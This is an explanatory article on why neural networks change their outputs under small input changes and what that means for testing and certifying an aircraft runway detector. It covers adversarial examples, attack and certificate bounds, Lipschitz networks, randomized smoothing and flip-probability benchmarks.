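# Brittleness of neural networks under small input changes, and what it means for repeatable tests and certification

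## Small input changes and the tests that safety-critical software must pass

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers collect thousands of labelled images, sounds or texts, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match most of the labels. These networks can recognise objects, read medical scans and find runways in camera pictures, often with high accuracy. But a network can be right on one input and wrong on another that a person can barely tell from the first. This tendency to produce wrong outputs after slight input changes is called brittleness.

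Sensitivity to small input changes is a nuisance in a photo app, but it makes a neural network harder to approve for use in an aircraft. Aviation authorities rely heavily on tests, and a test on one input is weak evidence if a nearly identical input can produce a different result.

Daedalean, a company in Zurich, built a runway detector and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A camera under the wing of a Cessna took 12.3-megapixel pictures at six frames a second. One network located the runway in the picture, a second measured its outline, and conventional software turned the outline into landing guidance. In a hypothetical failure, a detector of this sort finds the runway in one frame and misses it in the next, a sixth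 of a second later, when nothing outside has changed that a pilot would notice.

### From pixel values to an answer

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) provides runway pictures of 1024 by 1024 pixels for training and testing detectors. With three colour values per pixel, each picture is a list of 3,145,728 numbers. The first layer of a typical network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, replaces negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with different weights. The last layer produces scores. A classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. A runway detector proposes boxes in the picture, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, for instance 0.5.

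The weights do not change after training. Daedalean's network learned nothing in flight, however often the aircraft landed on the same runway. Such a network is a fixed mathematical function, so the same list of input numbers always produces the same scores.

Every possible picture can be represented as a point in a space with 3,145,728 dimensions. The function divides that space into "runway" and "no runway" regions, and the surface between them is the decision boundary. Suppose the detector's score is 0.53 on the first frame and 0.47 on the second. The two points are close together, but the boundary lies between them, so the detector reports a runway in the first frame and none in the second.

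*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) describes tests at Airbus of a landing system that passes on only the candidate box with the highest score. When a small input change gives a different box the highest score, the estimated runway corners jump to another part of the picture.

Engineers who work with video call this effect flicker. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, uses "detector flicker" for cases where an object drops below the confidence threshold from one frame to the next while still visible. It lists partial occlusion, lighting, motion blur and changes of scale as causes. *COVTrack++* (2026), on tracking many objects at once, reports flicker between consecutive frames that look almost the same. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV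 Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) found that in drone video, between 16% and 29% of pixel labels changed from one sampled frame to the next, depending on the method, and that the drone's own movement explained only part of the change.

### How large is a small change?

Whether two frames count as almost identical depends on how one measures the difference. Write $x$ for the first frame and $x + r$ for the second. The list of changes $r$ is the perturbation, whether noise, nature or a person caused it. Researchers mostly measure its size in one of two ways:

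- the largest change to any pixel value, $\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|$
- the straight-line distance, $\|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$, which is Pythagoras's theorem in millions of dimensions

The largest change to any single value and the straight-line distance between two inputs can rank the same changes in opposite order. In a 1024-by-1024 colour frame whose values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, brightening every value by one step gives a largest change of about 0.004 and a straight-line distance of about 7. Turning a single black pixel white gives a largest change of 1 and a straight-line distance of only 1.7. A pilot looking at the screen would probably not notice either change.

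Neither measure suits a moving camera well. If the aircraft banks by two degrees, the runway's edges fall on different pixels, and both distances can become large even though the scene is the same. Theau and Ducoffe therefore measure perturbations by degrees of camera roll and by a contrast factor. They treat up to five degrees of roll as the ordinary effect of crosswind and light turbulence, which a landing system must withstand. A guarantee limited to tiny changes in pixel values would not cover this roll.

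### The findings of 2013

Two groups independently published the effect in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper they reposted four years later, approached it from computer security and studied how easily an attacker could disguise a malicious file. They attacked classifiers that give each file a single score, positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. Starting from a malicious file, their method computes the direction in which the score falls fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats, staying within a set distance of the original. On a detector of malicious PDF files, adding five to ten keywords got nearly every file past a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum. The changes were visible, though. Anyone could see the difference in a handwritten "3" that the group had altered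 to make a simple classifier label it a "7".

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that changes too small to see could make a network mislabel a picture. They searched for the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. They altered a set of pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had recognised correctly, so that it labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale of pixel values from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

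Random noise reduced accuracy far less than perturbations chosen to cause errors did. On handwritten digits, chosen perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits barely readable to people, but the networks' accuracy was still 51%.

Simple arithmetic explains much of that gap. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same problem as deep networks. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,145,728 values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Raising every value with a positive weight by one step of 1/255, and lowering every value with a negative weight by the same amount, increases the score by about 12 because every change pushes it up. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, the score typically shifts by about 0.007 because the changes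 mostly cancel.

One might suspect a few unlucky networks. Szegedy and colleagues checked this by splitting a set of digits in half and training separate networks on each half. They took perturbations made for a network from the first half, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel, and fed the resulting pictures to a network from the second half, which got 43% of them wrong. Random noise of the same size caused 2.7% errors. Years of work on attacks and defences have followed, and the result of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is the one in its title. (Convolutional networks are the standard design for images.)

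### Telling brittleness apart from other faults

A missed runway in a test log can have causes that have nothing to do with brittleness, and the remedies differ.

Brittleness is different from the more familiar problem of low average accuracy. Accuracy is averaged over separate inputs, whereas brittleness concerns what happens near each input. The better digit networks in the 2013 experiments misread fewer than 2% of ordinary test images but were still brittle. Bougacha and colleagues trained a runway detector that scored 0.97 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection within its stated conditions. But the test pictures showed random positions along the approach rather than successive video frames, so the score could not have revealed flicker. Conversely, a program that reports "no runway" for every picture is perfectly stable but useless. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues,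 2026) makes the same point about mathematical proofs of stability. If a network is confidently wrong about a picture, the proof guarantees only that it will also be wrong about all similar pictures.

Networks also fail in conditions unlike their training. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector only on pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane, and it did well on other X-Plane pictures but poorly on those from every other source. Daedalean's system did not engage on a landing in low light, well outside its stated limits. While cruising between airports, it also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. Failures like these tend to last as long as the conditions do. The missed frame in the example, by contrast, comes in good daylight, right after a frame that the detector handled correctly.

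Balduzzi and colleagues use this difference in duration to infer where errors come from. Errors caused by difficult conditions persist from frame to frame, unlike those caused by a local jump in the network's function. On approaches from their training data, errors in the runway's outline stayed correlated for roughly three seconds, or 16 to 21 frames. This suggests that lasting difficult conditions caused a large part of the error on those approaches and that single-frame flips caused a smaller part.

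Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, uses "brittle" more broadly, for a system that works well within some bounds and poorly outside them, and argues that image classifiers are less brittle in that sense than their reputation suggests. When Lohn blurred, darkened and otherwise degraded a thousand pictures step by step, average accuracy mostly fell gradually. This is compatible with brittleness in the narrower sense, because the classification of each picture can change abruptly at a different level of degradation while the average still falls gradually.

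A fixed network gives the same answer to the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, unlike a program that draws random numbers. If the missed frame is replayed, the detector will miss the runway again, so the miss in flight came from a change in the picture and not from randomness in the program. Slow hardware can cause failures that look much the same from the cockpit. During two test approaches with hard turns, Daedalean's system lost the runway and found it again after a few seconds. The team traced this to an onboard computer that could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds.

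Finally, brittleness differs from vulnerability to an attacker. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from security, and Brau and colleagues keep the word "attack" for convenience while noting that nothing in their analysis "requires intent". Sensor noise or haze can also produce a harmful perturbation, though far less often than a deliberate search does. And some successful attacks don't depend on brittleness, as the PDF files with added keywords show. Lohn makes a comparison with cars, which nobody calls brittle just because anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid. Laws and locked doors help against saboteurs, but they don't stop a detector from flickering in ordinary haze.

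### Evidence before use

Certification is the step at which an authority, such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), accepts evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer gathers most of that evidence before the system enters service, through analysis, review and tests. The authority demands more when a failure would be more serious. The most critical aircraft systems may fail no more than about once in a billion hours.

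The stated range of conditions is called the operational design domain, or ODD. For their runway detector, Bougacha and colleagues specify an aircraft between 6,000 and 280 metres from the runway threshold, no more than three degrees to either side of the centreline, in optimal weather, approaching a runway with standard threshold markings. They allow 30 degrees of roll at the far end of the approach and only 10 near the runway. An ODD limits the evidence a developer must gather. For example, if the ODD excludes night approaches, the developer does not have to show that the detector works at night.

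This arrangement works fairly well for conventional software. Lohn gives the example of automatic braking, where a designer decides in advance how the car should respond to each radar and speed reading and writes those decisions as code that others can review and test. Designers don't write out a neural network's decisions in this way. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a hypothetical network that helps keep a landing aircraft on the runway's centreline, and assigned it to the class with the strictest requirements. They warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems. The FAA sponsored their report but does not treat it as policy.

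All evidence from testing assumes that a repeated test gives the same result and that the tested cases represent the untested ones. Brittleness undermines both assumptions. Suppose an inspector watches the detector find the runway on Tuesday and flies the same approach on Wednesday. The haze, light and camera noise differ a little, so no frame has exactly the same pixel values as before. If the detector now misses the runway, the inspector has two results for what was meant to be one test and no obvious way to choose between them. Untested cases are a harder problem. An engineer who has tested a braking rule at 50 and 60 kilometres an hour can read the code and confirm that nothing special happens at 55. A neural network has no such rule to read, and Brau and colleagues write that testing known cases gives no guarantee about untested perturbations. A large random sample of frames can still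 support a claim about how often the detector fails on average, but it does not show whether the detector will work on the frame right after one that passed.

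## The smallest change that alters the output

When a detector finds the runway in one frame and misses it in the next, its decision boundary must lie between the two frames. The distance from the first frame to the boundary is therefore at most the distance between the frames. This flicker gives only a rough upper limit, and only for frames the camera happened to take. To measure brittleness properly, researchers look for the smallest change to an input, in any direction, that alters the network's output.

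Write $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to an input $x$, and choose a way of measuring distance. The classifier is robust at $x$ up to a distance $\varepsilon$ if

$$f(x+r)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } r \text{ with } \|r\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Any $\varepsilon$ that satisfies this condition is a robustness radius of $x$. The shortest change that does alter the label is the minimal adversarial perturbation. Its length,

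$$\rho(x)=\min\{\|r\| : f(x+r)\neq f(x)\},$$

is the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. If $\rho(x)$ is 0.3, the label survives every change shorter than 0.3, and at least one change of length 0.3 alters it. Probability plays no part in this definition. A single bad direction among millions counts, even if random noise would almost never point that way.

Brau and colleagues summarize a whole network with one figure, its robust accuracy. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly and at which it is also robust up to $\varepsilon$. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 test frames correctly, and 60 of those 95 keep their label under every change up to 0.1. Its ordinary accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy at 0.1 is 60%. The two are equal at $\varepsilon=0$.

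### Bounds from above and below

Solvers can compute $\rho(x)$ exactly for small networks, but the computation required grows steeply with network size. Nobody can do this for a large network, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds on the distance instead.

An attack searches for an input change that alters the label. The length of any such change it finds is an upper bound on $\rho(x)$, the length of the smallest one. If an attack finds a change of length 0.6, $\rho(x)$ is at most 0.6, though a better search might find a change of length 0.2. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change up to a certain length alters the label. If that length is 0.1, $\rho(x)$ is between 0.1 and 0.6. If an attack finds nothing, a change that alters the label may still exist.

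Brau and colleagues show both kinds of bound around one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes such as ships and horses. When they moved the picture towards the decision boundary of ResNet-56, an ordinary network, the label changed after a straight-line distance of about 0.07, which is an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the label. For a second network, designed for certification, they proved a lower bound: the label stays the same up to a distance of about 0.24. The second network is certainly more robust for this picture, since its lower bound exceeds the first network's upper bound.

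For a whole test set, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both classified correctly and certified, is a lower bound. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, has one CIFAR-10 entry with both figures, a small five-layer network from 2020. The test allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps. The network's accuracy under attack is 32.64% and its certified accuracy is 32.24%, so its robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. This robustness comes with an accuracy of only 44.73% on unaltered images. Most of the other networks in the ranking have only the attack figure.

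### Why attacks overstate robustness

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts from the picture plus a small random change and computes, for every pixel value, which direction would increase the network's error. It moves each value a small step in that direction, trims any value that has moved farther than the limit allows, and repeats:

$$r_{t}=\text{trim}\big(r_{t-1}+\alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_r\,\text{error}(x+r_{t-1}))\big).$$

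Developers also use the same procedure as a defence, called adversarial training. They attack the pictures during training and teach the network the right label for the altered versions. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, and estimated that each such training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

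A search can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. It may stop too early or start in a bad place. Some defences also make the gradient uninformative without moving the boundary, so the search misses a wrong answer that is still nearby. To make tests harder to pass by luck, many researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two gradient searches that adjust their own step size, a search for the nearest point on the boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients.

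The choice of attack can change the measured accuracy considerably. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with a fast method had an accuracy, averaged over three training runs, of 51.31% under a 50-step gradient search with a limit of 8/255, and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Other networks in the same experiments, trained against a one-step attack with a limit of 12/255, had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness, because these networks still labelled 80% of unaltered pictures correctly.

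Even AutoAttack can miss perturbations that work, so RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular defence. As of April 2026, the second entry in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was the top-ranked network with an extra filtering step inserted among its layers. Under AutoAttack, the plain network's accuracy was 73.71% and the modified one's was 75.28%. Replacing the filtering step with a smooth stand-in when computing gradients lowered the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the plain network's. Another entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused perturbations computed on the network it was based on. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after more restarts of the search.

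Each network was the same for both figures. Accuracy measured by attacking a network can only fall as the search for attacks improves, so it is awkward evidence for an approval meant to last the life of an aircraft.

### A radius from the margin

A certificate has to cover every possible change, including those that no search would try. One way to do this is to limit how much the network's scores can change for a given change in the input.

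Let $F(x)$ be the list of scores for an input. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a change, so for straight-line distance

$$\|F(x+r)-F(x)\|_2\le L\,\|r\|_2 .$$

Let $m$ be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. When the input moves by $r$, the list of scores moves by some $d$ whose length is at most $L\|r\|_2$. The gap between two scores closes fastest if the leader falls and the rival rises by the same amount. Each then moves by $\|d\|_2/\sqrt{2}$, and the gap shrinks by $\sqrt{2}\,\|d\|_2$. No movement of that length can close it faster. The leader therefore stays ahead as long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|r\|_2$ is smaller than $m$, which gives the certificate

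$$\|r\|_2<\frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}} .$$

Rivals in third place or lower start farther behind, so the same bound covers them.

With a margin of 0.7 and $L=1$, the radius is about 0.49. Within that radius, all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can change by two steps of 1/255 at once, or a single value can change by 126 steps. With $L=1000$, the radius is about 0.0005. That is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, which is one step in one value, a distance of about 0.004. The certificate for $L=1000$ is therefore valid, but it guarantees only that an identical picture will get an identical label.

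The same change in brightness covers a greater distance in a larger picture. In the 1024-by-1024 runway frame, brightening every value by one step covers a distance of about 7, so a radius of 0.49 would not protect the detector from a change in exposure too small for any pilot to see.

A wide margin alone is not evidence of robustness. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would increase both the margin and $L$ a thousandfold and leave the radius unchanged. On the CIFAR-10 image that Brau and colleagues examined, ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of 0.07. The other network's certified radius of 0.24 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

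$L$ is hard to find. A network is a chain of layers, and its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. A network of only ten layers, each able to double a change, therefore has a bound of 1,024. But the product is the true constant only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

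A sharper estimate of the constant would help, but not enough. Brau and colleagues point out that ordinary training never pushes the boundary away from the training images, so even the exact constant could give tiny radii. Designers who want useful certificates have to control both the constant and the margin from the start.

### Networks that cannot amplify a change

The usual target is a Lipschitz constant of $L=1$. A layer of weighted sums multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any change. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, so it preserves distances and its constant is exactly 1. Replacing negative values with zero never increases a distance either. A chain of such layers therefore has a constant of at most 1, and the product of the layer constants becomes a tighter bound. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates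 for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this product for networks that label every pixel of an image.

An orthogonal weight matrix would soon stop being orthogonal under ordinary training, because each update changes the weights. Developers can add a penalty for departing from orthogonality, but this only keeps the matrices close to orthogonal. They can also train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and set the layer's weights to $\exp(\theta-\theta^{\top})$, which is orthogonal for any $\theta$.

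*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changed the update rule instead, so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. This reduced the computation enough to train networks of one to two billion weights, where earlier designs mostly had fewer than a hundred million. Image networks normally use small filters to combine information from neighbouring pixels, but the paper proves that a filter on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign. *LipNeXt* therefore shifts some channels up, down, left or right and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix them. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

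A Lipschitz constant of 1 still allows margins close to zero, so training penalises the network for any picture whose margin is below $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius the developers want. This usually lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat, partly because the distance between pictures with different labels limits their radii. If two such pictures are 0.4 apart, their radii cannot add up to more than 0.4.

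The scheme does not fit every kind of network. Attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks.

An assessor who accepts a certificate is trusting the program that computed it as well as the theorem behind it. A common method for computing the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives too small an $L$ and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues recount how a formal check of one published certifier exposed similar errors. In one demonstration, it declared a network robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded too often for the claim to be true. They add that LipNeXt trains with low-precision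 arithmetic, so its constant depends on rounding throughout the pipeline.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for any classifier, without a known constant. The radius in use today comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method builds a new classifier around an existing one, the base classifier, and works like this:

1. Choose a noise level $\sigma$, for instance 0.25 on the scale of pixel values from 0 to 1.
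2. Make many copies of the picture and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of every copy.
3. Run the base classifier on a small batch of copies and take the most common label as the answer.
4. Run it on a large second batch, count how often that label comes up, and compute a lower limit $p$ on its true probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
5. If $p$ is above one half, certify the label up to the radius

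$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. If the winning label has a probability of at least 0.9 at $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.32.

The formula is a Lipschitz argument in another form. Two nearby pictures produce heavily overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the vote cannot differ much between them. Brau and colleagues restate the theorem this way: when the picture moves by $r$, the quantity $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $\|r\|_2/\sigma$, however erratic the base classifier is. The winning label keeps its majority until this quantity reaches zero, and that takes a move of at least $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The full formula also uses the probability of the runner-up, $p_B$:

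$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The shorter version assumes the worst case, in which one other label gets all the remaining votes and $p_B=1-p$. If the base classifier also gives the winning label without noise, the probability that this noise changes its output (its flip probability) is at most $1-p$.

For a given $p$, more noise gives a larger radius, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers $p$. The base classifier therefore has to learn to recognise noisy pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, measuring distance as the sum of all the changes in pixel values. At a radius of 0.5, the certified accuracy of these methods was 10% to 13% with ordinary base classifiers, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It was 56% to 70%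 with base classifiers trained on noisy pictures.

Sampling puts a ceiling on the radius. Suppose all 100,000 copies in the second batch get the same label. The label's true probability could still be slightly below 1. If that probability is $q$, the chance of 100,000 agreeing votes is $q^{100000}$, and this chance falls to 0.1% at

$$q=0.001^{1/100000}\approx 0.99993 .$$

If all 100,000 noisy copies of an input receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's probability is about 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99993)$ is about 3.8, the certified distance can't exceed about $3.8\,\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma=0.25$. With ten million unanimous copies the limit would be about $4.8\,\sigma$, so a hundred times the computing increases the distance by roughly a quarter.

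Hu and colleagues object that smoothing's guarantee can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1% per picture, which they consider unacceptable where security is critical. They also object that certifying one picture takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs, so most researchers have tested the method on a thousand pictures or fewer. At 100,000 runs per frame, a camera that takes six frames a second would require 600,000 runs a second. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing replaces much of the sampling with calculation. Its developers report certification nearly ten times faster, but that would still be too slow for such a camera.

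Smoothing can also change the result of a repeated test when the vote is close, because the classifier draws new noise each time an engineer replays a frame. Engineers can avoid this by fixing the random numbers in advance.

### What the best networks achieve

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading ways to certify against changes measured by straight-line distance. The strongest attack-tested results come from adversarial training and measure a change by the largest difference in any single value. For CIFAR-10, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues at the top of RobustBench. Wu, Song and colleagues did slightly better with a transformer in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets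 Adversarial Robustness* (2025). For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four leading robust networks, and the table includes the best of them. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Data set | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy within the allowed change | Evidence | Source |
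|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 93.68% | 73.71% | attack | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 95.76% | 74.97% | attack | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 in every value | 82.45% | 44.07% | attack | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in every value | 79.7% | 62.3% | attack | Reznik and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | certificate | Hu and colleagues |
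| CIFAR-10 | straight-line distance 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | straight-line distance 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | certificate | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | straight-line distance 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | certificate | Hu and colleagues |

The 81.7% and the 73.71% can't be ranked against each other because they allow changes of very different sizes. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 covers a straight-line distance of 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 36/255, or 0.14. That radius is too small to allow every value to change by one step. The certified results come from a comparison of Lipschitz networks only. Smoothed classifiers may do better on ImageNet, where researchers have studied them extensively, if a probabilistic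 guarantee is acceptable.

For comparison, RobustBench lists a network with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but none under attack. Adversarial training therefore achieves a great deal, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, a loss that its developers seldom state. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 96.1% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The ten most robust networks on each data set, under the same per-value limits as in the table, score an average of 6, 21 and 13 percentage points lower. Some of that gap exists because robust networks have older designs. When Bunzel compared all 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same or the closest standard design, the average loss was 8.5 points.

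Certified networks lose more accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, LipNeXt mislabels 43% of unaltered photographs and certifies 41% at a radius of 36/255. Brightening a whole photograph by one step changes it by about ten times that radius.

Robustness improves slowly with larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted a curve to the results. The curve levels off at about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would take 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

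### Stable answers and correct answers

A robustness certificate guarantees that input changes up to a given size won't alter the output, whether or not that output is correct. Certified accuracy excludes wrong outputs, which testers can identify because they have the correct labels. No labels are available in flight, so a detector can miss a runway and still issue a valid certificate.

Requiring a stable output can be a mistake if the picture's meaning changes within the radius. To find out why their curve levelled off near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimate that about a tenth of all attacked pictures no longer fit the original label. In one case, changes of at most 8/255 per value had altered a picture of a horse so much that people no longer called it a horse. A network that agreed with them would lose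 a point on the benchmark. Three people are too few to estimate the share precisely, but a few clear cases are enough to show that a small change can alter a picture's meaning, at least in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

Robust networks also categorize pictures differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the images generated to make it disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given choice. Seventeen other robust networks provide a better test, since they had no part in creating the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were chosen to be difficult,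 so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

Camera roll on a landing aircraft is the opposite case, a large distance with no change of meaning.

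## How often ordinary variation alters the output

An operator needs to know how often the detector misses a runway in, say, a thousand slightly different pictures of it, as well as the smallest change to a picture that can cause a miss. Even an exact measurement of that smallest change does not give the miss rate, because haze, vibration and sensor noise may almost never alter the picture in that particular way.

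### Flip probability

The flip probability is the chance that a random perturbation of a stated kind changes the network's output. Let $D$ be the distribution that the perturbations come from, and let $\tau$ be one of them, such as a slight blur. The flip probability at an input $x$ is

$$\text{FP}(x)=P_{\tau\sim D}\big[f(\tau(x))\neq f(x)\big],$$

and researchers usually average it over a test set. They compare each output with the network's own output on the unaltered picture, so they need no correct labels. A change from a wrong answer to the right one also counts as a flip.

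A network's flip probability depends on $D$, so *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) fixes in advance a family of changes, such as exposure shifts, blur and JPEG recompression, and a distribution for drawing from it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that this choice can matter a great deal when they tested networks on ImageNet-P, a benchmark of slightly altered photographs. They turned each ImageNet test picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before, for example by sliding the picture one pixel to the left, and the flip probability is the share of neighbouring pairs of frames that get different labels. For noise, they instead compared each noisy frame with the clean original. The ResNet-50 figures below are derived from its published ratios to AlexNet.

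| Change | AlexNet (2012) | ResNet-50 (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5% | 3% |
| Tilt of the viewpoint | 7% | 4% |
| Sideways shift | 11% | 5% |
| Rotation | 13% | 7% |
| Change of scale | 24% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 24% | 14% |
| Shot noise (from the graininess of light) | 30% | 17% |

No camera in flight produces any of these distributions exactly, so none of the figures is a failure rate for a landing system.

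The measured rate of change also depends on how changes are counted. Suppose a label changes once, halfway through a sequence of 31 frames, and stays changed. Only one of the 30 pairs of neighbouring frames differs, a rate of 3%, but about half the frames differ from the first.

### Measurements up to 2024

The companion benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of heavier damage, including fog, snow and motion blur, at five strengths each, and counts errors against the correct labels. ResNet-50 made 23.9% errors on clean pictures, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and its errors on damaged pictures averaged 77% of AlexNet's. But the damage added slightly more errors to ResNet-50 than to AlexNet (105% as many, by the benchmark's relative measure), so ResNet-50 did better on damaged pictures mostly because it was already more accurate on clean ones. Its flip probabilities on ImageNet-P, by contrast,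 did fall, to an average of 58% of AlexNet's.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested how one-pixel shifts affect six networks, using 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. In one test, they cropped a square from each photograph, then moved the square diagonally by one pixel and cropped again. The label changed for roughly 5% to 14% of pictures, depending on the network. In another, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The label changed for nearly 30% of pictures in the worst network. People cannot see the difference in either test. The networks had trained on cropped photographs but not on shrunken ones with black surroundings, and Azulay and Weiss argue that training makes a network robust to shifts only in pictures that resemble its training pictures.

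One explanation for this sensitivity to small shifts is that many layers save computation by keeping their results only at every second position. If a unit responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, the network will register a wheel on an even pixel but miss the same wheel on an odd one. Several such layers in a row compound the effect. In one of the tested networks, the last layer keeps one position in 60 in each direction, so the design guarantees an unchanged result for only one shift in 3,600.

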